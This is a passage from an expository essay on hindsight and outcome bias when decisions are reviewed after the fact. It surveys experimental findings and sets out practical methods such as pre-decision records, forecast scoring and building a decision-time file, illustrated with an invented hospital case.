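# Protecting reviews of past decisions from knowledge of the outcome

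## What knowing the outcome does to a review

Courts, hospitals, regulators and companies review past decisions to assign blame or learn from them. Reviewers usually know how a decision turned out, which the person who made it did not know at the time. Psychologists have studied how this knowledge affects reviewers' judgments since the 1970s, and they distinguish two errors. Hindsight bias means overestimating how foreseeable an outcome was after learning what happened. Outcome bias means rating a decision as better or worse because of its result, even though the decider had the same information either way. The two often occur together, but a procedure that reduces one may not reduce the other.

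In an early experiment, Baron and Hershey (1988, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*) asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind decisions, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) down to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man with a heart condition to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from the operation itself. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student judged this decision twice, at widely separated places in a list of 15 cases, once with the operation succeeding and once with the man dying. The mean rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Over all seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, the gap averaged 0.70.

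The students saw the 8% risk both times, so the death gave them no reason to think the operation was riskier than the physician had believed. Their ratings changed because of the result itself, which is outcome bias. Hindsight bias would arise if the file omitted the 8% and the students had to estimate the risk themselves. Those who knew of the death would tend to estimate a higher risk, and would then fault the physician for accepting a danger that had seemed smaller at the time. So a reviewer who has the original risk estimate may be fairly safe from hindsight bias and still rate the decision lower because the patient died.

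Baron and Hershey also tested gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know, to try to rule out the possibility that students might have disbelieved the file and assumed the physician had known something more. In the gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and at −6.5 when he lost. The experimenters also asked eight participants in the medical study whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no. Four of the eight were sure that they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings to the successes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the medical study with 692 online participants, found the effect again when each person saw only one ending.

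### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports experiments that established hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage was about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four ways it might have ended. A foresight group read only the passage, without learning the outcome. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence giving the "true" ending. Each group got a different ending, so three of the four learned something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

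| Ending of the war | Probability given by the foresight group | Probability given by the group told of this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons of this kind. In all 24, people who were told an ending had happened rated it as more probable than the foresight group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Few of them thought the ending inevitable. The less likely an ending had looked to the foresight group, the more a report of it raised people's estimates. This matters for reviews because an institution is most likely to open one after something bad that hardly anybody expected.

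Fischhoff's explanation is that people immediately absorb an outcome into what they already know about the case, so that the whole makes sense. He called the result "creeping determinism". This account fits the ratings he collected of how relevant each statement in the passage had been to the way the war ended, on a seven-point scale. Students who believed that the British had won gave 5.78 to the statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and the foresight group gave it 4.28. The same thing happens in a real investigation when a memo that mentioned a fault, and was one paper among many at the time, reads as a warning after the fault has caused an accident.

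Later research has added to this explanation without replacing it. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that no single theory covers all the findings. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three levels: misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), seeing the event as inevitable ("It had to happen"), and believing that one could have foreseen it oneself. An outside reviewer made no forecast to misremember, but the people the reviewer interviews often did. In an early study that Fischhoff describes, students estimated what would come of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked some time after the trips to recall those estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had occurred. Even a decision-maker's honest recollection of what he or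 she expected is therefore poor evidence once the outcome is known.

People who learn how a war ended may reasonably revise their estimates, because the ending is evidence about such wars. Fischhoff himself noted that someone who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four indistinguishable struggles could properly raise the 50% estimate after they won a fifth. His other two experiments are better tests of whether people are making an error, because they put a question that has a right answer. In one, he told students the ending and asked them to respond as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates still exceeded those of the foresight group by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 points among students who had no such instruction. In the other, students who knew the ending had to guess what fellow students who did not know it had said. The ending was no evidence that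 those fellow students had known it in advance, yet the guesses were 8.7 points too high.

### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, put the average effect of hindsight bias at small to medium. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of r = .17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) coded 252 effects from 95 studies and reported a mean d of .39, with a 95% confidence interval from .36 to .42. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) within a group. For groups of equal size, an r of .17 corresponds to a d of about .35, so the two results are close.

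If the ratings in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a d of .39 means that the two distributions overlap by about 85%. A randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nobody could tell from a single estimate whether the reviewer had known the outcome.

The shift matters more when a review ends in a yes or a no. Suppose reviewers find fault whenever they judge the probability of the bad outcome to have been above some fixed level, and half of a foresight group would judge it to be above that level. With a d of .39, about 65% of reviewers who know the outcome will do so, which changes 15 in every 100 verdicts even though the file contains nothing new. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham made a similar calculation. They found that the bias might change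 the decisions of anywhere from no one to a maximum of 7 to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people had learned about the outcome.

These averages may be too high or too low for case reviews. Both meta-analyses found unusually large effects for "almanac" questions, which ask for general knowledge such as the height of a tower, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories. However, in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, a thesis on what institutions can do about the bias, Gordon (2014) argues, without measuring it, that the bias is probably stronger outside the laboratory, where people care more about how their judgment makes them look. Recent attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success,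 by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants and a mean d of 0.60, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Two failures are weak evidence against averages that are each based on about a hundred studies, but they are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact percentages.

Guilbault and colleagues also report that studies using some technique to reduce the bias did not, on average, show smaller effects than the rest. An average over many different techniques can hide one that works, so each has to be examined separately, which requires a common measure of the effect.

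The outcome effect is the natural measure of how much knowing the outcome changes a review. It is the difference between ratings of the same file by reviewers told of a good outcome and reviewers told of a bad one. In the heart case it was 0.90 points. To test a defence, an experimenter randomly assigns reviewers to four groups, with good or bad news and with or without the defence, and compares the gaps. If reviewers without the defence rate a file at 5.0 after good news and 3.8 after bad, the gap is 1.2 points. If reviewers with the defence rate it at 4.9 and 4.0, the gap is 0.9. The defence has then removed 0.3 of the 1.2 points, or 25% of the outcome effect. Percentages make it possible to compare experiments that used different rating scales, but a percentage calculated from a small gap or a few dozen reviewers can vary widely by chance.

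A fifth group that is told no outcome, the foresight group, is worth the expense. Suppose this group rates the file at 4.6, while a stern instruction brings the other groups' ratings to 3.9 whatever outcome they are told. The outcome effect is then zero, but every reviewer who was told an outcome is still harsher than the foresight group.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

The strongest objection to all such defences is that outcomes are evidence. Careless decisions go wrong more often than careful ones, so a reviewer who refuses to look at the result discards information. Wittlin (2016) makes this case for American courts in *Hindsight Evidence* and argues that they should admit outcomes more often than they do.

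The reasoning is Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability using new evidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 decisions are careless, and careless decisions fail 10% of the time and careful ones 2% of the time. There will then be 20 failures from careless decisions and 16 from careful ones, so a reviewer who knows only that a decision failed should raise the chance that it was careless from 20% to 56%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the two failure rates, 10% to 2%, which Wittlin calls the likelihood ratio. When luck plays a larger part, the ratio is closer to one and the reviewer can infer less from the outcome. If careless decisions failed only 3% of the time, a failure would raise the chance from 20% to just 27%.

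Baron and Hershey accept that, with nothing else to go on, it is reasonable to presume that a bad outcome came from a bad decision, and that nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that worked. But they distinguish what only the decider knew from what the reviewer also knows. An outcome can help a reviewer guess at what only the decider knew, such as how large the risk looked or whether there had been a warning. Once the reviewer has all of that information, the patient's death doesn't help to show whether the physician was right to operate at a known risk of 8%.

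By the same arithmetic, a failure changes a reviewer's estimate less once the file has nearly settled whether the decider was careless, and not at all once it has fully settled this. A reviewer who reads that the decider ordered the right tests, consulted the right people and wrote down sensible reasons would put the chance of carelessness at 2% instead of 20%, before considering the failure. Even if the ratio of failure rates is still five to one, the failure raises this only to about 9%. That is a rise of 7 percentage points, compared with 36 for someone who has not read the file. If the file instead shows that the decider skipped a required check, so that carelessness is already 95% likely, the failure adds another 4 points.

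Wittlin, writing about law, draws much the same boundary. She separates two steps in judging a decision, which are finding out what the circumstances were and deciding whether the conduct was acceptable in those circumstances. She argues that outcomes are relevant only to the first. Her leading example is *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 federal appeal. A police officer had shot a driver who, by the officer's account, reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed. The majority kept that fact from the jury because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges thought it was relevant to how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer, both of which were in dispute. The argument for telling the jury would have been much weaker if there had been a clear film of the movement.

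Deciding whether the outcome is evidence is harder when someone is accused of misjudging a risk. Wittlin then requires both that the outcome tend to show that the estimate was wrong and that a wrong estimate tend to show that it was unreasonable. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance of rain for a day that stays dry. If current meteorology could not have predicted the cause, the dry day has no bearing on the forecaster's competence, because a competent forecaster would have been just as wrong. If nobody knows why the day stayed dry, it has a little bearing on the forecaster's competence.

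This disagreement also affects how one reads the experiments. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging by outcomes is justified, and criticised research that had not shown it to be a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic form of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "if A, then B" and the presence of B to A, and that one can study judgment by outcomes without first settling whether it is a bias. The charge of fallacy holds against anyone who reasons that a decision was probably careless because it failed and careless decisions tend to fail. Whether it was probably careless also depends on how common carelessness is, as the drop from 56% to 9% shows. But Hershey and Baron's warning still stands. If the reviewers in an experiment saw only a thin summary of the decision, part of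 the outcome effect may be sound inference, and a defence that removes the whole effect may remove some good judgment too. An outcome effect of zero is clearly the right target only where the reviewers had all the information the decider had.

In practice no file is complete, and some deciders have reason to leave things out. Baron and Hershey regard outcomes as most useful when deciders are motivated to deceive their evaluators. A bad result is therefore a fair reason to look harder for missing information, but a poor reason to lower the grade of a decision whose basis is already known. Yet raters in their study marked gamblers down for losing, even though a roulette wheel had determined the result.

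### Where a procedure can act

Gordon sorts the known remedies by what they do to the reviewer's task. Some restructure it, some correct the verdict afterwards (by raising the standard of proof, for instance), and some take either the judgment or the biasing information away from the reviewer. For a body designing a review, sorting them by when they take effect is more practical, because some can only be used early.

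Before anyone knows the outcome, the decider can make a pre-decision record, which is a dated account of the options, evidence, expectations and reasons. After the outcome, a case manager has to prepare the file and can limit it to what the decider had or could have obtained by the date of the decision. The case manager also controls what the reviewers learn and when. In outcome-blinded review, they never learn how the case ended, and in staged disclosure, they learn it only after committing to a judgment. Reviewers can also be asked to apply a standard fixed in advance, or to consider the opposite, which means thinking of ways the case could have ended differently.

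Some of these measures answer the objection about evidence better than others. When the file contains little information, hiding the outcome deprives reviewers of useful evidence, for the reasons Wittlin gives. A good pre-decision record reduces that loss because it gives reviewers information that only the decider would otherwise have.

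## Recording a decision before its outcome is known

When nobody wrote down what a decision-maker expected, a review has to rely on memories that the outcome has already altered. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) measured this effect using forecasts about President Nixon's 1972 trips. Students at two Israeli universities estimated the probability of fifteen possible results of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Nobody warned them that they would be asked about their estimates again. Between two weeks and several months later, over a hundred of them filled in the same questionnaire, with instructions to repeat their original figures and reconstruct any they had forgotten. They then marked which events they believed had happened.

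For events that they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance. For events that they thought had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, little better than chance. According to lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical recollections, a student who had given an event a 30% chance would remember about 65% if they thought it had happened and about 26% if they thought it had not. These figures are rough, because some points on the lines rest on five or fewer judgments.

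Stating a forecast did little to protect students' memory of it. Some students had missed the first session and had to say what they would have predicted, and their answers leaned towards the known results much as the recalled forecasts did. A forecast made aloud in a meeting but not written down may therefore be worth little more to a later review than no forecast.

The distortion can appear within minutes. Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, in *I would not have done that*, had 300 people search a grid of 36 squares for hidden black ones, losing a point for each white square they touched. The experimenters then offered them $2 to repeat their first-round guesses exactly, typically a little over two minutes after that round ended. The players had touched 13.78 white squares on average but repeated only 8.61. In a second game, 100 players recalled 70% of their correct choices and 63% of their wrong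 ones. That game required one choice per turn, so bad play didn't create more moves to remember, as it did in the first game, where simple forgetting might explain the result.

The error also depends on whether the person remembering made the decision. Louie, Rajan and Sibley (2007), in *Tackling the Monday-Morning Quarterback*, reviewed experiments in which people judged their own decisions or other people's. Deciders tended to see their successes as foreseeable and their failures as unforeseeable, while in most studies observers saw both as foreseeable. After a failure, an interviewer may hear from the decider that nobody could have known and from a colleague that it was obvious. Both may be sincere, but neither account shows how large the risk looked at the time.

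### Giving people back their own notes

Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, propose that such errors occur because people who cannot recall an old judgment make it again using what they know now. In their example, a colleague named Peter thought Al Gore would win the 2000 US presidential election but later remembered picking George W. Bush. In their model, Peter compares the candidates on one point at a time, starting with the point he considers most predictive, and stops when a point favours one candidate.

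Before the election, Peter did not know which candidate scored better on the economy. He knew that people found Gore dull, but he had no view of Bush's charisma. Neither man was the sitting president. Peter therefore chose Gore on the fourth point, because Gore belonged to the party in office. After Bush won, Peter came to see him as charismatic. When Peter later worked through the same list, charisma favoured Bush, so he stopped there and arrived at Bush. He had not lied about his choice, but he had filled a gap in his earlier knowledge without noticing.

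If this is right, restoring what people knew at the time should reduce the bias. *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective* (Davies, 1987) and *Hindsight bias: a by-product of knowledge updating?* (Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2000) tested this on people who had made estimates, learned the outcome and then tried to recall their estimates. According to Gordon, participants who got back the notes they had taken while estimating showed less hindsight bias. Hoffrage and colleagues also found that what people remembered knowing had shifted towards the answer. Across their two studies, the model accounted for about 75% of the cases in which a recalled judgment moved towards or away from the answer.

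In a short forerunner of that work, *Cognitive Reconstruction in Hindsight*, Hertwig and Hoffrage controlled what participants knew by teaching them half of the values for saturated fat, calories and protein in 36 foods. They then asked which of two foods contained more cholesterol. In a second session, participants recalled their choices and the facts they had learned, one group after seeing the true cholesterol values and another without seeing them. For each person and each pair of foods, the model predicted whether the remembered choice would shift towards the correct answer, shift away from it or stay the same. It was right 82% of the time in the group that saw the answers and 87% in the other.

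Writing down reasons may help even if nobody rereads them. In a study using general-knowledge questions, Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988) found that people recalled their first estimates with less bias when they had given reasons for them. The textbook *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1994) attributes this kind of benefit to a stronger memory of the forecast.

All these experiments tested people's recall of their own estimates. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage distinguish this "memory design" from the "hypothetical design", in which people who never made a forecast judge what was foreseeable, as historians and outside reviewers do. Gordon points out that the notes may have worked simply as reminders. A reviewer reading somebody else's notes has no earlier estimate of their own to recall. The notes might still help by drawing the reviewer's attention to reasons for expecting a different result,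 but the reviewer might also pick out the sentences that fit what happened, as Fischhoff's students did with the passage on the Gurkhas.

In 2014 Gordon knew of no test of whether relying on documents from the time reduces hindsight bias. None of the experiments above followed a working organisation to see whether keeping decision logs made its later reviews fairer. An organisation could test this itself by giving only half of the reviewers the pre-decision record and comparing how much the outcome influenced each group's judgements.

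### What an entry should contain

An entry begins with the decision, the person who made it, and the date and time, which establish what information the decider could have had. It then lists the options the decider rejected, with a reason for each. Without this list, a reviewer who knows that the chosen option went badly is likely to compare it with an imagined alternative that had no risks.

The entry should list the evidence by document, version and date, with very little summary, because a summary can be slanted and adding detail may not help. Gordon cites a 1981 experiment by Pennington in which a longer description of an event produced more hindsight bias than a short one. The entry should also list evidence that the decider knew was missing. People who know the outcome fill in gaps like Peter's blank for Bush's charisma without noticing, and only a note made beforehand will show a reviewer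 that the gap existed.

Anyone who disagreed should have their objection recorded in their own words. The decider then gives a probability for each of a few named outcomes, defined clearly enough that two people would later agree on whether each had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth's students frequently disagreed with one another, and with press reports, about what had happened on Nixon's trips, so each outcome needs a deadline and a source that will settle whether it occurred. Finally, the decider records what would change the decision, so that a reviewer can check whether the decider acted on bad news when it came.

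The following entry is invented. A hospital is replacing the software that its doctors use to order drugs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Switch all 14 wards to the new software on Saturday 7 March 2026. Keep the old system available for 30 days. |
| Decided by, and when | Chief operating officer, 12 February 2026, 16:10. |
| Options rejected | *One ward a week:* staff who move between wards would have to use two systems. *Wait until June:* the supplier stops supporting the old system on 30 April. |
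| Evidence seen | Supplier's test report, version 3, 2 February. Results of a two-week trial on two general wards: 3,100 orders, 4 displayed with the wrong dose, all 4 caught by pharmacists. |
| Evidence known to be missing | No trial in intensive care. No test with all wards connected; the supplier has promised one by 20 February. |
| Dissent | Head of pharmacy would delay intensive care by four weeks. Her own note of 12 February is attached. |
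| Forecasts, to 7 June 2026 | Software unavailable for more than two hours on any one day, by the system log: 20%. Any ward returns to the old system: 10%. The hospital's incident panel names the software as a cause of serious harm to a patient: 3%. |
| What would change the decision | Orders take more than five seconds to appear in the supplier's test, or fewer than 90% of staff have completed training by 2 March. Either would delay the switch by at least four weeks. |
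| Locked | 13 February 2026, 16:10. |
| Addition, 21 February 2026, by the project manager | Supplier's test received 20 February: orders appear in 1.8 seconds. Added because the entry listed this test as missing. Decision unchanged. |

Suppose that in April a patient in intensive care receives ten times the intended dose because the screen displayed the wrong unit. The entry shows reviewers that the person who made the decision put the risk of serious harm at 3%, knew that nobody had tried the software in intensive care, and overruled a pharmacist who wanted to wait. Reviewers can then ask whether 3% was a sensible estimate after a trial with four wrong doses, and whether the reasons for including intensive care were good enough. Without the entry, they would have to ask people who already knew about the overdose whether anyone had seen the danger.

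A record made before the outcome is known may count against the person who made the decision, as well as defend someone who had bad luck. It does not rule out outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's heart case, people judging the decision knew that the risk was 8%, and the outcome still influenced their judgments.

### Two systems in use

Auditors of companies listed in the United States have to keep records under AS 1215, the documentation standard of their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work must be able to understand from the file what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The file must also identify who did the work and who reviewed it, with dates. It must include information that contradicts the auditors' final conclusions on significant matters, and disagreements within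 the team about those conclusions.

Under the standard, auditors must finish the necessary work before they release their report, and they then have 14 days to assemble the final set of documents. The Board shortened this limit from 45 days in an amendment adopted in 2024, which gave smaller firms an extra year to comply. After the deadline nobody may delete anything, and the firm normally keeps the file for seven years. Auditors may still add documents, but each addition must carry its date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason. If the company collapses two years later, a reviewer can therefore separate what the auditors wrote at the time from what they wrote afterwards.

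In a major British police investigation, the senior investigating officer keeps a policy file, adding the main decisions and the reasons for them as the case proceeds. In England and Wales, a statutory code under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires investigators to record relevant information when they obtain it, or as soon as practicable afterwards, in a form that others can retrieve. This includes negative information, such as people at the scene reporting that they saw nothing unusual. Recording negative information is useful well beyond policing, because people can easily leave a check that found nothing out of a log, and it is then hard to prove later that they made it.

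Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, tells reviewers to judge risk decisions by the quality of the decision-making, not by the outcome. It largely leaves officers to decide whether to record a decision, using their professional judgment of how likely and how serious the possible harm is. This keeps the paperwork manageable, since officers could not log every decision they make in a day. But it also lets officers choose whether to record decisions for which they may later be reviewed, and the detail they record depends on how risky the decision seemed at the time. Records are therefore most likely to be missing for decisions that looked safe but went wrong.

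Neither set of rules requires numerical probabilities, so a reviewer can learn from either kind of file why someone thought a risk acceptable, but may not learn how large they thought it was. If the files don't include probabilities, the reviewer also can't use them to check how accurate the person's estimates were over the years.

### Scoring recorded probabilities

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability estimate was right. If someone gave a decision a 10% chance of failing and it failed, the estimate may still have been right. With many forecasts, a reviewer can group them by probability and count how often the events happened. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance should happen.

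Fischhoff and Beyth checked the calibration of roughly 1,900 forecasts of the Nixon trips, first with the probabilities students originally gave and then with the ones they remembered giving. The original forecasts were fairly well calibrated except at the low end. Students later reported that 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened. A forecaster who relied on memory would therefore have had no reason to become more careful about calling things impossible.

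The outcomes of a few decisions are weak evidence of how well the decider estimated the risks. Suppose that someone makes ten decisions, each correctly estimated to have a 10% risk of failure, and that the failures are independent. The chance of no failures is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and the chance of exactly two is 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸, or about 19%. That leaves a 7% chance of three or more, so an organisation with fifty such deciders should expect three or four of them to have at least three failures each, even though all their estimates were correct.

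If the true risk had been 25%, three or more failures would have occurred about 47% of the time. Three failures are therefore a reason to check how the decider estimates risk, but they do not show that the estimates were wrong. A longer record makes it much easier to tell luck from error. With 100 decisions at a true risk of 10%, the chance of 15 or more failures is again 7%, but the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. These figures assume that the failures are independent. If all ten decisions relied on the same supplier, one bankruptcy could make them all fail, and a cluster of failures would be weaker evidence about the decider's estimates.

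The Brier score is a common way to reduce a set of forecasts to one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the results, where a result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the software in the hospital's entry fails for three hours one day and neither of the other two outcomes occurs, the squared differences are 0.8² = 0.64, 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.03² = 0.0009, which average about 0.22.

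Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by writing the probability they believe. If someone believes that the probability is p but writes q, their expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 10% has an expected score of 0.13 if they write 30% and 0.09 if they write 10%.

The score also rewards telling risky decisions from safe ones. If one of ten decisions fails, a forecaster who gave each a 10% risk scores 0.09. A forecaster who gave a 50% risk to two of them, including the one that failed, and 0% to the other eight scores 0.05. Both are well calibrated, but the second forecaster's figures are much more useful to anyone deciding where to add safeguards.

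The method is weakest for rare disasters. Someone who writes 2% but believes 10% raises their expected score by only 0.0064, which would be hard to distinguish from luck for a long time. The hospital's entry therefore also includes forecasts of smaller problems, such as outages, that happen often enough to check. Scores also cover only the chosen option, since nobody learns what the rejected ones would have led to.

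### How records go wrong

People who expect blame may write entries to protect themselves, for example by listing every conceivable hazard without saying how likely any of them is, so that whatever goes wrong will appear under "risks identified". Requiring a probability for each named outcome makes this harder, because an author who inflates every risk will, over dozens of entries, have predicted far more trouble than occurred. Forecasts take time to write and score, and they introduce some false precision, since few people can tell a 3% risk from a 4% one. If scores affect pay, deciders will also prefer to forecast things that are easy to predict, so somebody else should choose at least some of the outcomes.

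Late edits are easier to prevent. A system can timestamp each entry, lock it after a day and keep every later version. An organisation that does not trust its administrators can also lodge a digital fingerprint of the locked file with an outsider. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. It can show that the text has not changed since the fingerprint was lodged, but not whether the text was true. Someone could still lodge two contradictory entries and later produce only the convenient one, so the outsider should also number the entries and keep a list.

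Locking an entry prevents even honest authors from quietly correcting a mistake, so the audit standard's rule for dated additions is worth copying. If the version history captures every early draft, people will do their thinking somewhere else and paste in a polished result. It is better to lock the finished entry and leave drafts untracked.

Dissent tends to go unrecorded when the decider writes the only account of the meeting. An objection to including intensive care can become "the group discussed timing". The remedy is a separate note that the dissenter writes before the outcome is known and that the decider cannot edit. But such notes take little effort to write, and some people will file one against every decision so that they can claim to have predicted any failure. Asking dissenters for probabilities on the same named outcomes as the decider, and scoring them too, shows which of them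 can tell bad decisions from good ones. It may also discourage junior staff who have a well-founded worry they can't quantify, so a note without a number should still go on file.

Fear of litigation is the hardest of these problems because the fear is often reasonable. In an American civil case, the other side can generally obtain relevant documents unless a legal privilege protects them. A lawyer for the patient's family could read the hospital's 3% figure to a jury as proof that the managers knew someone might be hurt. Managers who foresee this may write less, or nothing, and reviewers must then rely on recollections or other papers. British policy files raise a similar concern because prosecutors must disclose material that could reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the defence.

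Legal protection could make it safer to keep candid records, but existing protections often cover a later review and not the original record. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, for example, protects certain safety analyses that health-care providers prepare for specialised safety organisations, but not medical records or other original patient or provider records. Extending protection to records made before a decision could deprive an injured person of the best evidence that someone knew of the risk and ignored it.

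A narrower rule would let courts see the record but forbid anyone to treat a risk estimate alone as an admission of fault. Jurors who have seen a written estimate of 3% may find that instruction hard to follow. Any rule should apply to favourable and unfavourable entries alike. If an organisation could produce the records that help it and withhold the rest, courts would have good reason to distrust all of them.

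## Reconstructing what was known at the time

Many decisions under review have no pre-decision record, and even a good record leaves out messages the decider never saw. Someone then has to assemble a decision-time file for reviewers, containing only what the decider had or could have obtained by the date of the decision. This is usually the case manager, who knows the outcome and may unintentionally choose papers that point to it. It helps to set the rules for what goes into the file before anyone opens the archive.

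### Building the file

The first step is to establish when the decision was made, to the hour if possible. A signature or a minuted vote makes this easy. But many harmful decisions are decisions to let something continue, which have no obvious date. A case manager who works backwards from an accident will tend to choose the day after the clearest warning arrived, which makes the decider look as bad as possible. It is fairer to take the dates from the decider's own calendar (approvals, scheduled reviews, the last day for cancelling) and to treat each one as a separate decision with its own file. In the hospital example, the chief operating officer approved the new software on 12 February but could still have delayed it on 2 March, the deadline for staff training. A document from 24 February therefore belongs only in the file for the second decision.

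The case manager then collects documents that people wrote at the time, such as emails, minutes and test reports. The file should show when each document was written and when it reached the decider. For a document that people edit continually, such as a shared spreadsheet, the file should contain the version from the day of the decision. *The Field Guide* (2017), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's handbook on investigating human error, also draws on interviews and on recordings of the process itself. Interviews should come last and stay in a separate part of the file, because interviewees already know the outcome. Gordon thinks that keeping strictly to documents from the time, rather than later interviews, may partly restrain a reviewer's tendency to tell a story.

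Search terms can also bias the file. After an overdose caused by a wrong unit on a screen, a search for "wrong unit" will find every early sign of that fault and none of the other concerns that needed attention at the time. It is better to collect everything the decision-maker received about the project over a fixed period, including warnings about problems that never occurred. Suppose suppliers sent the hospital 40 safety notices in a year, and one concerned a fault that later injured a patient. A reviewer who sees only that notice will wonder how anyone could have missed it, and needs the other 39 to judge whether it looked any different from the rest.

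In the last step, the case manager labels each item with the furthest of four stages it had reached by the decision date. An item *existed* if someone had the information. It was *obtainable* if the decider could practicably have got it in time, for example by asking the supplier. It was *delivered* if it reached the decider's inbox or came up at a meeting the decider attended. It was *noticed* if the decider took it in, which a reply, a question or a change of plan might show. Items that existed but were not obtainable stay out of the decision-time file. They go on a separate list, because they may still reveal a fault in how the organisation passes on information.

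Hindsight can easily return when someone judges what information was obtainable. Once the cause of an accident is known, the question that would have uncovered it seems obvious. The case manager can guard against this by recording how long an answer would have taken, and whether people in similar positions usually asked that question before projects that went well. It may be impossible to establish whether the decider noticed a piece of information. A log can prove that someone opened an email, but not that they understood it, and the absence of a reply proves very little. In such cases, the right label for the information is "delivered, not known whether noticed".

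### A warning that stopped at the help desk

The timeline below continues the invented hospital case, which ended with the overdose in April. The decision under review is the chief operating officer's choice on 2 March to let the switch go ahead on 7 March.

| Date | Item | Stage reached by 2 March | Criticism it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | A nurse at another hospital enters a wrong-unit error in that hospital's private incident log. | Existed | None of the officer. One can ask why the other hospital did not share the report. |
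| 9 February | The officer receives the full trial results. Page 31 shows that two of the four wrong doses were unit errors. The officer opens only the summary. | Delivered | The officer should have read further, or the author of the summary should have mentioned the units. |
| 12 February | The head of pharmacy asks for a four-week delay in intensive care. The officer replies and refuses. | Noticed | The officer's reasons for refusing were poor. |
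| 24 February | The supplier emails a notice about wrong units to the hospital's IT help desk. A technician files it and forwards it to nobody. | Obtainable | The officer should have asked whether any notices were outstanding, or the hospital should have had a rule for forwarding them. |
| 9 March | The supplier advises customers to stop using the software in intensive care. | Did not yet exist | None. The item stays out of the file. |

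The hospital had received a warning eleven days before the switch, but the officer had never seen it. If a newspaper reported only that the hospital had received the warning, the report would be true, but readers would probably conclude that the managers had ignored it. A reviewer can accuse someone of ignoring a warning only if that person noticed it. The officer might instead be faulted for failing to ask about the supplier's notice, and a reviewer can test that by finding out whether hospital managers normally ask about outstanding notices before such a switch. The possible charge over page 31 is careless reading, which depends on how long the report was and what else the officer had to read that week.

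The officer may still deserve blame. A reviewer could decide that the officer should have looked at the full results after four wrong doses in a two-week trial, or should have given the head of pharmacy's objection a better answer. If the officer also designed the help desk's procedures, the officer would be responsible for the missing rule on forwarding notices too. But designing those procedures was an earlier decision, and a reviewer would need a separate file to judge it.

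The sorting also depends on the date. On 12 February, when the officer first approved the switch, the supplier had not yet written its notice, so the notice cannot count against the approval. A review that treats "the decision to switch" as one event would probably miss this.

### Why the action made sense

An investigator who knows that the technician filed the notice still does not know why. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker (2002) warns that an investigator can easily become a "retrospective outsider", who looks back on events that seem to lead to an inevitable outcome and points out where people went wrong. He argues that this explains little and may not help prevent a recurrence. An investigator should find out why the action made sense to the person at the time. The premise of *The Field Guide* is that anyone who really understands how the situation developed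 will also understand what people did in it.

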